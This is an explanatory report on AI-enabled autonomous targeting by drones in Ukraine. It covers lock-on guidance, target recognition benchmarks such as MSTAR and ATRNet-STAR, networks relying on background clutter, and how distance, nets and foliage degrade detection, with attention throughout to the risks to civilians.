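# Can autonomous targeting be trusted among nets, decoys and civilians?

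## What does a weapon do when it picks its own target?

Autonomous targeting means that software aboard a weapon chooses what to strike without a person approving the choice. The weapon is typically a small drone that carries an explosive and destroys itself when it hits. People still launch the drone and set the area it flies to, but the software determines whether it dives at one truck or at another parked thirty metres away. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, uses the definition in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

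Such weapons were largely theoretical until the war in Ukraine. Bondar (2026) concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has probably used one in combat there. Loose vocabulary makes it hard to tell how common they are. CSIS notes that Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of autonomy, and Ukrainian sources often call a drone "autonomous" when it has only some automatic navigation. The term "AI drone" is even looser, covering at least three different functions.

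### Three functions that share a name

Most of the AI on small attack drones in Ukraine is lock-on guidance, which the industry also calls "last-mile targeting" or "target lock". A pilot watches video from the drone's camera and selects an object on the screen. Software then steers the drone to that object, even if the link to the pilot fails on the way. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a demonstration outside Kyiv in which a pilot selected a moving car, saw the lock confirmed on the monitor, and let go of the control stick while the drone flew itself to the car. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the technique to focus tracking in a digital camera. The simplest software tracks a patch of the image that a person has already judged worth attacking, and need not be able to recognize what the patch shows.

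Automatic target recognition searches sensor data for objects and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or person. It can do this for a human, who then decides what to do. It also runs on reconnaissance drones, such as the American Skydio X10D. In Martyshchenko's *Znaishov – urazyv* (2026), a Radio Svoboda report, a Ukrainian soldier said that a pilot may not see the target at all when the AI, from a kilometre away, has already drawn a square around it.

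With autonomous targeting, the output of that same recognition software goes straight to the steering.

| Function | Who finds the object | Who chooses it for attack | Who steers the last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Target recognition with human approval | Software | Person | Person or software |
| Autonomous targeting | Software | Software | Software |

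The lower two rows can describe the same drone with the same camera and trained model. They differ only in the approval step, which a designer can remove in software. This is one reason outsiders find it hard to tell from a wreck, or from a company's brochure, which of the two they are looking at.

### One frame, from the camera to the motors

Suppose a drone approaches a village, using software to search for military trucks. One truck is parked at the edge of a wood, partly under the branches. A farmer's tractor and trailer are on the road, and an inflatable tank is in a field.

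The camera delivers thirty or more images a second, each a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The grid goes to the detector, a neural network trained on thousands of example images to respond to the patterns typical of each class of object. The detector draws a box around anything that resembles one of these classes and labels it with the class name and a confidence score. In this invented frame, it might return "truck, 0.84" for the vehicle under the trees, "truck, 0.58" for the tractor and "tank, 0.77" for the inflatable.

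A score of 0.84 measures how strongly the image matches the truck class, on the detector's own scale. It is easy to misread as an 84 per cent chance that the box holds a truck. To find out whether 84 out of 100 such boxes contain trucks, people have to test the detector on images like the ones the drone will meet.

The software then applies a threshold, a number that someone set before the flight. At 0.60 it keeps the truck and discards the tractor. It also discards the inflatable, because tanks are not on this mission's list. A tracker links the remaining box to the matching box in each following frame, so that the software follows a single object through the video. Older trackers follow a set of pixels and can lose them when a vehicle drives through shadow. Newer ones recognise the vehicle again as it passes through shadows or treelines, according to The Kyiv Independent. Finally, the steering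 software converts the box's position into flight corrections. In the module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, one algorithm follows the target, another manages the flight, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

The targeting software must run on a computer that a small drone can carry. The large models behind consumer chatbots run in data centres, which a drone cannot reach once it loses its connection, so developers train small, specialised models instead. The images these models receive are often poor, because most Ukrainian drones have carried cheap analogue cameras.

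A person can make decisions at several points in this chain. Before launch, someone chooses the search area, the classes that count as targets and the threshold. During the flight, a pilot can pick the object, approve a box the software proposes, or just watch and call off the attack if necessary. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* explains the customary labels. A human is "in the loop" when they take part in the critical decision itself, and "on the loop" when the system performs some stages alone while they monitor it and can intervene.

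Jamming removes all the in-flight options at once. A jammer drowns out the drone's radio signals, so the pilot receives no video and cannot get commands to the drone. People's control is then limited to the decisions they made earlier. With lock-on guidance, those include the pilot's choice of target, but nobody can change it. If a passer-by steps out beside the vehicle, the pilot will not know and cannot turn the drone away.

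If a weapon's software only proposes targets and the link to its operator breaks, no one can confirm them, so the designers must have decided in advance what the weapon does next. The Latvian company Origin Robotics chose a cautious design for Blaze, a drone that intercepts other drones. A person confirms each engagement, and Blaze destroys itself if its link breaks, UNIAN reported in August 2026, citing Business Insider. Another designer could let the software attack the target it proposed without confirmation, and the weapon would then be targeting autonomously.

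### What can go wrong

If someone lowers the threshold in the village scene from 0.60 to 0.50, the software accepts the tractor as a truck. Accepting something that is not a target is called a false alarm. If someone raises the threshold to 0.90, the software discards the real truck, which is a miss. With a given detector, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both takes a better detector or better images.

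Precision is the share of accepted objects that are real targets. If a batch of drones accepts 50 objects and 40 of them are real targets, precision is 80 per cent, regardless of how many targets the drones missed. Manufacturers also use the word for how close a weapon lands to its aim point, even if it is aimed at the wrong object. ZIR System, a Ukrainian maker of add-on targeting modules, told CSIS that its precision in this second sense was roughly 90 centimetres.

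Clutter is anything else in the scene that can hide the target or resemble it, such as the tractor or a row of sheds. Occlusion occurs when something hides part of an object, as the branches hide part of the truck. A decoy is a false target built to pass for a real one, such as the inflatable tank. Both armies deploy many of them.

Domain shift, a less obvious problem, is a difference between the images a model learned from and the images it receives in use. In 2022 a volunteer team that later became the Ukrainian defence ministry's Avengers group trained its models on footage from stationary cameras along main roads, when Russian columns were driving across the country. Then the Russians withdrew from the north, free movement along the roads mostly stopped, and the team had to work with drone footage, which showed vehicles at different angles, sizes and resolutions. The models became much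 less useful, although the tanks had not changed. The team later built a separate test set showing the same tank in several colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath an anti-drone net.

### "Recognised as a truck" and "lawful to strike"

Even a detector that made none of these errors would classify objects only by their appearance. ZIR's software, for example, distinguishes infantry, civilian automobiles, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. It would label two trucks of the same make and colour "truck" even if one carried shells and the other flour. Under the law of armed conflict, whether a strike is lawful depends on other facts, including who is using the object, for what purpose, and what harm the strike would do to people nearby.

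Precision also depends on what counts as a correct identification. Suppose a weapon accepts ten targets as trucks and all ten are trucks, but four belong to civilians who use them for civilian work. The software's precision is 100 per cent for trucks but at best 60 per cent for lawful targets. A developer who reports only the first figure is telling the truth, but a commander needs the second.

The size of the gap depends on the class of object. A tank is a military object almost by definition, although its crew may have surrendered. It is much harder to infer military status from the shape of a truck, and harder still from a human figure. Kateryna Bondar told The Kyiv Independent in 2025 that the software could tell a tank from a human being, but that telling a soldier from a civilian was still an unsolved problem. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software compares the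 camera image with earlier examples and steers towards the match, but does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. A weapon can even be dangerous because it recognises an object correctly. According to Ukrainian investigators cited in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was most likely looking for propane tanks at a petrol station.

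### Why both armies want more of it

Soldiers and engineers most often cite jamming as the reason for autonomy. CSIS found that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger installations to disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, and hills and buildings block radio signals. Lock-on guidance is a good solution to the portable jammers. The Fourth Law's module takes control for the last 500 metres, so a pilot can choose the target before the drone enters the jammed zone.

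A pilot cannot choose the target when jamming covers the whole search area or the target lies far beyond radio range, because the pilot never sees it. Jamming is an argument for letting a drone select its own target only on these flights, where a mistake could also have the most far-reaching consequences. One expert warned UNN that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might develop an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones select their own targets, since they spend so much of their flight over Russian cities.

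The shortage of pilots also favours autonomy. Estimates usually put Russia's advantage in manpower at about three to one. Flying a first-person-view drone, which the pilot steers by hand using video from its camera, takes long practice, and the signal can lag by two or three seconds. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. Lock-on guidance reduces the skill needed, and CSIS reports that soldiers learn to operate drones with such features in half an hour to a day. It does less to reduce the number of people needed, because somebody still has to find and select each target. One person can direct many drones only if software does some of that work. Pilots have also become prime targets, as Kramer notes, so an army that needs fewer of them near the front loses fewer.

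Bondar names electronic warfare, the denial of satellite navigation and mass attrition as the pressures on the Russian side. A drone with no radio link also helps the attacker because it gives off no control signal for a detector to pick up.

Some of the enthusiasm for autonomous targeting warrants skepticism. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law and sells such software, told NPR that an army that refuses to let AI make decisions will lose to one that allows it, because human control takes minutes or longer. Bondar has said she suspects that marketing is behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

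### What is in use

Lock-on guidance has spread quickly from a small base. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. In 2025 The Kyiv Independent called last-mile targeting "fairly standard issue" on first-person-view drones, and in August 2026 UNIAN described it as a feature of many Ukrainian models. The best-known system is The Fourth Law's TFL-1, a module with a camera and a small computer that completes the attack after a pilot marks the target. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly a drone that carries it. The Hornet, a mid-range strike drone from Perennial Autonomy, stays in contact with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal and uses lock-on guidance when a steep dive breaks the connection.

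Target recognition is also being automated. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that one company had automated 95 per cent of an interceptor drone's attack sequence, leaving the operator to select the target and give the order. Observers have described a version of Russia's Geran long-range attack drone with automatic recognition and guidance.

Few weapons choose their own targets, and what outsiders know about them comes mostly from wreckage. The V2U is a Russian loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and then crashes into what it finds. Bondar judges it likely to be fully autonomous because it has no components for operator control, carries a capable computer and has been observed selecting targets independently. Some examples of the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, now carry a camera and an Nvidia computer but no antenna. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio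 expert and defence adviser, had previously seen that arrangement only on the V2U, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He says both sides are in the first stages of combat testing weapons that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, confirmed that Ukraine's tests are taking place in Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

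A missing antenna proves that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but not that its software chose the target, let alone chose well, since a drone can also fly to coordinates stored before launch. In the Zaporizhzhia case, the computer was unencrypted, so investigators could read which kinds of object the software was meant to find. Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports that Bondar was still saying late in 2026 that drone autonomy fell short of its promise. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says that Russia is already sending AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans against Kyiv, but that their target recognition still makes a significant number of errors.

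## How well can software recognise a large, stationary military vehicle?

A tank parked in an open field is one of the easiest targets for software to recognise. Its hull is rigid, so its appearance depends mainly on the viewing angle, distance and light, whereas a person changes shape with every step. It is also several times longer than a person is tall, so it fills more of the image at the same distance. Few civilian machines resemble it, and the software only has to tell a handful of classes apart.

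Commanders can make the task even easier by choosing where the drone searches. In an area that civilians have left, the drone passes few tractors or vans, so even a mediocre detector raises few false alarms. The same detector would do worse near a working farm. The software can also check a parked vehicle in many frames, but successive frames are nearly identical, which limits the benefit. A detector that mistakes a combine harvester for a tank in one frame will probably do so again in the next.

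Software should be most reliable at picking a target when the target is a large, stationary military vehicle. The evidence comes from reports by manufacturers and soldiers in Ukraine, and from three decades of published experiments on radar images.

### Ranges and hit rates from Ukraine

According to CSIS, better software has extended the distance at which drones recognise targets from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and does not describe any test that produced these figures.

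A drone that recognises a vehicle only at 300 metres is already at the edge of the zone that a portable jammer covers, while one that does so at 1 kilometre has some 700 metres to spare. To interpret a range, however, a reader also needs to know how often the software found the vehicle at that distance and how many other objects it wrongly accepted. Lowering the threshold lengthens any detector's range but causes more false alarms. The reader also needs to know whether "recognise" means detecting that something is a vehicle or identifying it as a tank, which takes more detail.

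CSIS puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told The Kyiv Independent that one brigade using his products had gone from 20 to 80 per cent, but he sells the products, the results were preliminary, and the article doesn't give the number of flights. The improvement is closer to a doubling when compared with highly skilled pilots, who operators told CSIS hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time by hand.

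Even if exact, the Ukrainian hit rates measure only how well drones reach a target that a person has already picked. In an invented example, a pilot selects 100 objects, of which 70 are real military vehicles and 30 are wrecks or decoys. Flying by hand, the pilot hits 20 of them, about 14 real and 6 false. With lock-on guidance, the drones hit 80, about 56 real and 24 false. The hit rate has quadrupled, but the share of real targets among the objects struck is still 70 per cent, because it depends on the pilot's selection. If software selects the objects instead and is right only half the time, the drones still hit 80 of 100, but only 40 are real. The chance of striking a real target is the chance of choosing one multiplied by the chance of reaching it. Autonomous targeting changes the first factor, which the Ukrainian hit rates don't measure.

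There is little evidence from Ukraine on how well software selects targets. CSIS writes that target recognition performs well in controlled environments and becomes less precise in real war, but it gives no error rates for either. The available error rates come from a different sensor.

### Radar and the MSTAR benchmark

Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, makes pictures from radio echoes. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes from many points along the path into an image as sharp as a much larger antenna would produce. SAR works at night and in nearly all weather. The pictures are hard to read because a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, surrounded by speckled ground.

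*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts its history in 1978 with Seasat-A, the first satellite to carry synthetic aperture radar (SAR). In 1993 Lincoln Laboratory in the United States proposed the classic three-stage design for a recognition system. The first stage scans a large scene and discards areas that obviously contain no target. The second tries to separate real targets from natural clutter among the remaining candidates, and the third assigns a class. Engineers originally chose by hand which features to compare, such as the arrangement of the strongest reflections. Since the 2010s, neural networks have learned the features from examples.

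Most of those networks were trained on one set of radar images, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory collected between 1995 and 1997. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it. The standard test uses ten vehicles: two tanks, four armoured personnel carriers, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image shows a single vehicle on grass, in the centre of the frame. The radar resolves details of about 30 centimetres, so a vehicle six to ten metres long spans only 20 to 33 distinguishable cells.

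Under the protocol, researchers train the network on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees, meaning that the radar looks 17 degrees below the horizontal, and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. The network must classify each test image as one of the ten vehicles. Modern networks get about 99 per cent right, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

This test is harder than a weapon's task in one respect, because it penalises the network for confusing a BTR-60 with a BTR-70, two similar Soviet personnel carriers that an attacker would hardly care to tell apart. In other respects it is much easier. It covers only the third of Lincoln Laboratory's stages, since somebody has already found the vehicle and cropped the picture around it. It includes no empty fields or farm machinery, and the network cannot answer "none of these". A score of 99 per cent therefore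 does not measure how often the network would mistake something outside the ten classes for a target, which is the kind of error that endangers a farmer on a tractor.

### Learning the grass

MSTAR has another weakness. The brightness and texture of the ground differ slightly from one vehicle type to another, and the same differences recur in the test images, so a network can score well by recognising the ground instead of the vehicle. Details of the collection that might explain this pattern are not public. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces the discovery to Schumacher and colleagues, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods owed their high scores to this shared background.

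In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network that scored 98 per cent on complete MSTAR images. When they blacked out the background in the test images, leaving the vehicle and its shadow visible, accuracy fell to 33 per cent. Hiding the vehicle instead reduced it to 27 per cent, so the surroundings mattered almost as much as the vehicle.

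Accuracy varied widely between vehicles. From the vehicle alone, the network recognised the anti-aircraft gun 99 per cent of the time, but the T-72 tank only 16 per cent of the time. With the clutter included, its accuracy on the T-72 was 94 per cent. From the clutter alone, it still identified the BTR-70 correctly in 70 per cent of images.

The fall to 33 per cent does not show how much of the score depends on the vehicle itself. Belloni and colleagues trained the network on complete pictures, so the large black areas in the test were new to it and may have lowered the score whatever they covered. The team also points out that radar pulses can bounce between the vehicle and the ground and show up outside the vehicle's outline, so part of the "clutter" may carry information about the vehicle's shape.

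Shaya avoids the first problem by masking the training and test images in the same way. He trained one set of networks on whole images, another on images with a square covering the vehicle, and a third on only the contents of the square, which included the vehicle and a little ground around it. On MSTAR, the networks trained on whole images scored 99.1 per cent. Those trained with the vehicle covered still scored 73.3 per cent when only a 16-pixel-wide frame remained around the edge of the image. Covering a smaller square raised this only to 74.9 per cent, so the clue is spread through the clutter, and bounced echoes near the vehicle are unlikely to explain it. The third set scored 98.5 per cent.

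Either clue is thus enough for a good score, and the headline number cannot show which one a network has used. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, tried to measure the mixture with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are three regions of the image: clutter (C), vehicle (V) and shadow (S). Write v for the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible. The contribution of the clutter is then

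⅓[v(C) − v(nothing)] + ⅙[v(C,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,V,S) − v(V,S)],

which is the average gain from adding the clutter, over every order in which one could add the three regions.

Across eight networks that scored between 93 and 98 per cent on the test, clutter supplied between 27 and 50 per cent of the total contribution to the networks' output. The network with the highest score, 98.2 per cent, relied on clutter the most, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the network that relied least on the vehicle. When Li and colleagues evened out the brightness of the clutter relative to the vehicles, the networks relied on clutter less, but the larger ones could still use its texture.

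Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, cut the vehicles out of MSTAR images and set them against other radar backgrounds, including roads, trees, small buildings and car parks. The accuracy of networks trained on the original images fell to between 50 and 60 per cent on the altered ones. It rose back above 90 per cent when the team also varied the training backgrounds, using a separate pool of scenery. The radar images of the vehicles therefore contain enough information to identify them, and a network will learn to use it if the background in the training images doesn't indicate which vehicle is shown.

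*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) applied three methods for showing which parts of an image influence a network's output, and concluded that its network classified MSTAR vehicles from the target alone, without using the background clutter. This is compatible with Shaya's experiment, which established that the background is sufficient for a fairly high score, but not whether a given network depends on it. We therefore can't assume from a network's score that it ignores the background.

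### A newer benchmark and a change of scene

Liu and colleagues built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, from mini cars to trucks, in five settings: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. A drone-mounted radar imaged them at downward angles of 15 to 60 degrees. The vehicles are off-centre and the ground varies, so one might expect software to stop using the background to identify them.

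Shaya found that it survives in the benchmark's standard test, which divides the images at random, 70 per cent for training and 30 for testing. As he remarks elsewhere in the paper, a vehicle seen from neighbouring directions produces near-duplicate images, and a random split puts them on both sides. The benchmark also has a stricter test, in which networks train in the two simple settings and face the three cluttered ones. His results, in per cent correct, are these:

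| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Surroundings removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes in training and test | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

The networks in the bottom row scored 96.8 per cent on new images of the scenes used in training, but 22.8 per cent on images of other scenes. Removing the surroundings raised that second score by eight points, so the background had been causing errors.

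Even with the surroundings removed, the networks got fewer than a third of the images right. Eight points is still a small part of the fall, so something other than the distant background must account for most of it. One possible cause is the ground left inside Shaya's square. The square measures 80 pixels on each side and the median box around a vehicle only 45, so roughly two-thirds of what remains is still ground. Trees and buildings in the cluttered scenes also hide vehicles or mix their own echoes with the vehicles'. The training set for this test is smaller too, about three-fifths the size of the one Shaya used for the standard test.

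The 22.8 per cent figure does not predict how well software would recognise tanks, because separating 40 civilian models, some of them small cars from rival makers, is much harder than separating a tank from a lorry. The comparison between the same networks in familiar and unfamiliar places is still relevant to tanks. Shaya's result falls within the range of Liu and colleagues' baselines for the new scenes, which he quotes as 12.9 to 33.6 per cent for networks using the same kind of image. The experiments with parts of the image removed come from Shaya alone, though he has published the code.

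A bigger model, SARATR-X, did not help. Its developers first trained it on about 180,000 radar images to teach it what radar targets look like in general. On images with the vehicle removed, it scored four to six points higher than Shaya's ordinary network, which had started from photographs, so it relied more on the background. The two networks scored practically the same on whole images in the standard tests. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent.

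### Unfamiliar angles and unfamiliar vehicles

MSTAR's training and test images were taken at radar angles only two degrees apart. Shaya measured how larger differences affect accuracy. He trained every network on the same number of ATRNet-STAR images but varied the angles. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent when tested at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the images over more angles did not improve accuracy.

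He then simulated a reference library with gaps. Thirty types of vehicle had training images at the test angle, and ten had images only from 45 degrees away. The networks recognised the ten incomplete types 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when all 40 types lacked images at the test angle. They labelled nearly 90 per cent of the images of incomplete types as one or another of the thirty complete types. Shaya describes these as confident misidentifications, although his published results include only the labels, not the confidence scores. The networks recognised the thirty complete types 69 per cent of the time, so a user who checked only those would not have noticed the problem.

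Geng and colleagues tested several ways for software to reject vehicles it had not been trained to recognise. They set the rejection threshold so that the software accepted 95 per cent of images of familiar vehicles, then showed it a type they had left out of training. It rejected only 23 per cent of images of the T-72 tank and 19 per cent of images of the M548, a tracked American military truck. Nine-tenths of the training images were computer simulations, which probably made the results worse. Rejection worked almost perfectly when both of the trucks in the collection were left out of training, but when one was included, the software tended to accept the other as familiar. Mistaking a T-72 for another tank makes no difference if a weapon is meant to attack tanks, but the same kind of mistake could lead a weapon meant to attack army trucks to target a civilian lorry.

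### From the benchmark to the field

A high score on MSTAR supports only the claim that software can tell a few known military vehicles apart when the sensor, viewing angle and type of terrain match its training. That claim looks solid, because networks do almost as well when researchers cut away the surroundings pixel by pixel. Heiligers and Huizing did this in 2018 and reported a score of 97.2 per cent. A high MSTAR score is no basis for predicting performance in another district or against vehicles on which the developers collected no data.

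The numbers do not apply to the small attack drones in Ukraine, because those carry cameras. Photographs show colour and outline, and Geng and colleagues argue that networks for ordinary photographs cope better with changing backgrounds because they train on millions of varied pictures. Even so, a network trained on photographs can also learn to rely on the background. Belloni and colleagues cite one that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers train their models on small datasets, so they are poorly placed to overcome this problem with more data. If most of their pictures of howitzers show treelines, a detector may partly be recognising the treelines, and it will appear highly accurate until the guns move into a town.

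A developer would need further tests to support a stronger claim. Shaya recommends publishing any accuracy figure alongside the accuracy with the vehicle removed and the accuracy with the surroundings removed, which takes two extra training runs. A test for a weapon would also need to include entire districts that were absent from the training data, and scenes with no target.

He proposes one safeguard for systems already in use. The radar's viewing angle is always known, so the software can compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and send the image to a human analyst when the gap is large. A drone that selects its own target beyond radio range cannot consult an analyst. Its designers could only program it to hold its fire in such cases, so it would fly past some real tanks.

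## What do nets, foliage, distance and weather do to recognition?

In the MSTAR radar images, each vehicle sits in the centre of the frame with nothing in front of it. A drone over the front in Ukraine is more likely to see a truck from far away, through branches, a net or sometimes a wet lens. Some of these conditions arise by chance, while others, such as camouflage netting, are meant to hide the vehicle. None of them imitates a target, as a decoy does, or exploits the weaknesses of a particular detector, as a computed paint pattern does.

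Nets, foliage, distance and weather mostly cause a detector to miss targets. They also cause false alarms indirectly, because a detector usually gives a half-hidden truck a lower confidence score, and a threshold low enough to keep such trucks also causes more tractors to be flagged as targets.

### How many pixels a target covers

Distance limits recognition even in clear air over an empty field. The number of pixels that an object spans in the image is

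pixels = focal length in pixels × object size ÷ distance.

The focal length in pixels measures how strongly the camera magnifies, and is calculated from the image width and the field of view. For an image 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, it is 320 ÷ tan 30°, or about 554.

| Distance | Vehicle 7 m long | Person 0.5 m wide |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 78 pixels | 5.5 pixels |
| 100 m | 39 pixels | 2.8 pixels |
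| 300 m | 13 pixels | 0.9 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 3.9 pixels | 0.3 pixels |

At 300 metres, the vehicle spans fewer pixels than the 20 to 33 cells it would span in an MSTAR image, and a person beside it is about one pixel wide. A weapon could be committed to attacking a vehicle while the people standing next to it are still barely visible to the weapon's camera.

CSIS's average recognition range of 1 kilometre must therefore depend on better optics than these or a looser definition of "recognise". With a longer lens, a 640-pixel camera could give the vehicle 32 pixels at 1 kilometre, but its field of view would be only about 8 degrees. It would then cover a strip 140 metres wide at that distance, compared with about 1,150 metres for the 60-degree lens, so the drone would need far longer to search the same ground.

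Researchers conventionally count an object as small if it covers less area than a 32-by-32-pixel square, and as large if it covers more than a 96-by-96-pixel square. With the 60-degree camera, a vehicle 7 metres long and 3 metres wide, seen from directly above, counts as small until the drone comes within about 80 metres. A drone diving at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in three seconds. A standing person seen from the side counts as small beyond 16 metres.

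Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, measured how size affects detectors that anyone can download. They compared six versions of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), the family that includes much of the free software on Ukrainian drones, with two versions of DETR, a newer design. They tested the detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 videos, which the team's partners shot at a military site in France and near Kongsberg in Norway. The footage shows tanks, howitzers, personnel carriers, civilian cars and people, some partly obscured by trees or rain. The detectors had not been trained on this footage and had to label each object only as "person" or "vehicle".

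The team scored the detectors by average precision (AP), which summarises how precise a detector remains as its threshold falls and it finds more of the real objects. A perfect detector scores 100. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the box a person drew, and the strict version of AP averages the results for required overlaps between 50 and 95 per cent. On this strict version, the best detector overall, a DETR model, scored 54.9 on large objects, 25.0 on medium ones and 7.7 on small ones. No detector reached 10 on small objects filmed from the air.

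The strict score exaggerates the problem for a weapon. Shifting a ten-pixel-wide box sideways by two pixels cuts the overlap to 67 per cent, but a drone steering by that box would still hit the vehicle. Some detectors also lost marks for leaving a tank's barrel outside the box. When only 50 per cent overlap was required, further training on civilian drone pictures of Chinese towns raised the best score on the aerial frames from 18.7 to 27.1. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military images for training. They did not score partly hidden objects separately, and all their aerial frames come from France and all their ground-level ones from Norway, so their figures cannot show how much trees, rain or snow lower the detectors' scores.

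### Nets as barriers and as clutter

Ukraine has hung nets over more than 2,200 kilometres of road near the front since April 2025, according to defence ministry figures in UNN's *More than 2,200 km of anti-drone protection has been installed*. Reporters quoted by the South China Morning Post watched soldiers hang green nets from four-metre poles along kilometres of road in the Donetsk region. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) says nets cover every street in the town of Izium, so both soldiers and civilians there live under them. A detector trained on pictures that showed nets mainly around military vehicles might treat the net itself as evidence of a target, much as the radar networks did with the grass.

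A net catches an attacking drone's propellers and hides or breaks up the view of whatever lies behind the net. The first effect does not depend on recognition. ArmyInform's *Trucks were simply burning on the road* (2026) points out that nets stop even drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Nets would also stop a drone that steers itself, even if its detector were flawless.

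The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) reports that Russian units use groups of drones to poke holes in the netting and keep other drones loitering near the ends of the net tunnels. A vehicle loses both its physical protection and its visual cover when it leaves a tunnel.

A drone must see a net before it can get past it. Militarnyi's *Russians scale up the use of nets against drones* describes a two-kilometre tunnel of plastic and fabric mesh near Chasiv Yar, whose builders expected Ukrainian pilots to overlook it on poor analogue video. Defense Mirror's *Russian Forces Use Volleyball Nets to stop Ukrainian FPV Drones* similarly claims that pilots have little time to spot nets at bends in the road. Neither report includes a test, and both concern human pilots.

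Few experiments have tested how well small drones see mesh. *Skyshield* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, having tested several sensors on a steel wire 0.86 millimetres thick and a kite string 0.33 millimetres thick. A depth camera and a laser scanner missed both completely. A colour camera with an image 3,840 pixels wide picked up only faint traces, which the background easily obscured. These results fit the pixel formula, by which the wire would fill the width of one pixel in the 640-pixel camera only within half a metre. A line narrower than a pixel can still darken it slightly, but a twig in the background can have the same effect.

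An event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures, did show both threads clearly. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on its output scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 means that the detected line coincides exactly with the real one, while two conventional line-finding methods scored 0.12 and 0.13. But an event camera responds to every moving edge, so busy backgrounds remain a problem. *Saranga* (2026) tested ultrasound on a palm-sized drone. The drone succeeded in 17 of 21 trials among thin poles, but the poles were at least 1.5 centimetres thick, and neither experiment used a net.

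How much a net hides depends on how much of the view its cords cover. Cords 2 millimetres thick, spaced every 10 centimetres in both directions, would cover about 4 per cent of what is behind them when seen face on. From more than 55 metres away, each opening is narrower than one pixel of the 640-pixel camera, so the grid disappears and the net only adds a little of its colour to the vehicle's. From a shallow angle of 10 degrees, the crosswise cords appear closer together, and the covered share rises to about 13 per cent. An open net like this could stop a drone but would hardly hide a truck, while dense fabric mesh would do both. ArmyInform says that road nets make it harder for drone operators to aim, but does not say by how much.

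### Partly hidden vehicles

A wall that hides the left half of a tank leaves the right half fully visible, which is often enough to identify the tank. Falling snow may hide just as much of the tank in total but leave no part of it unobstructed.

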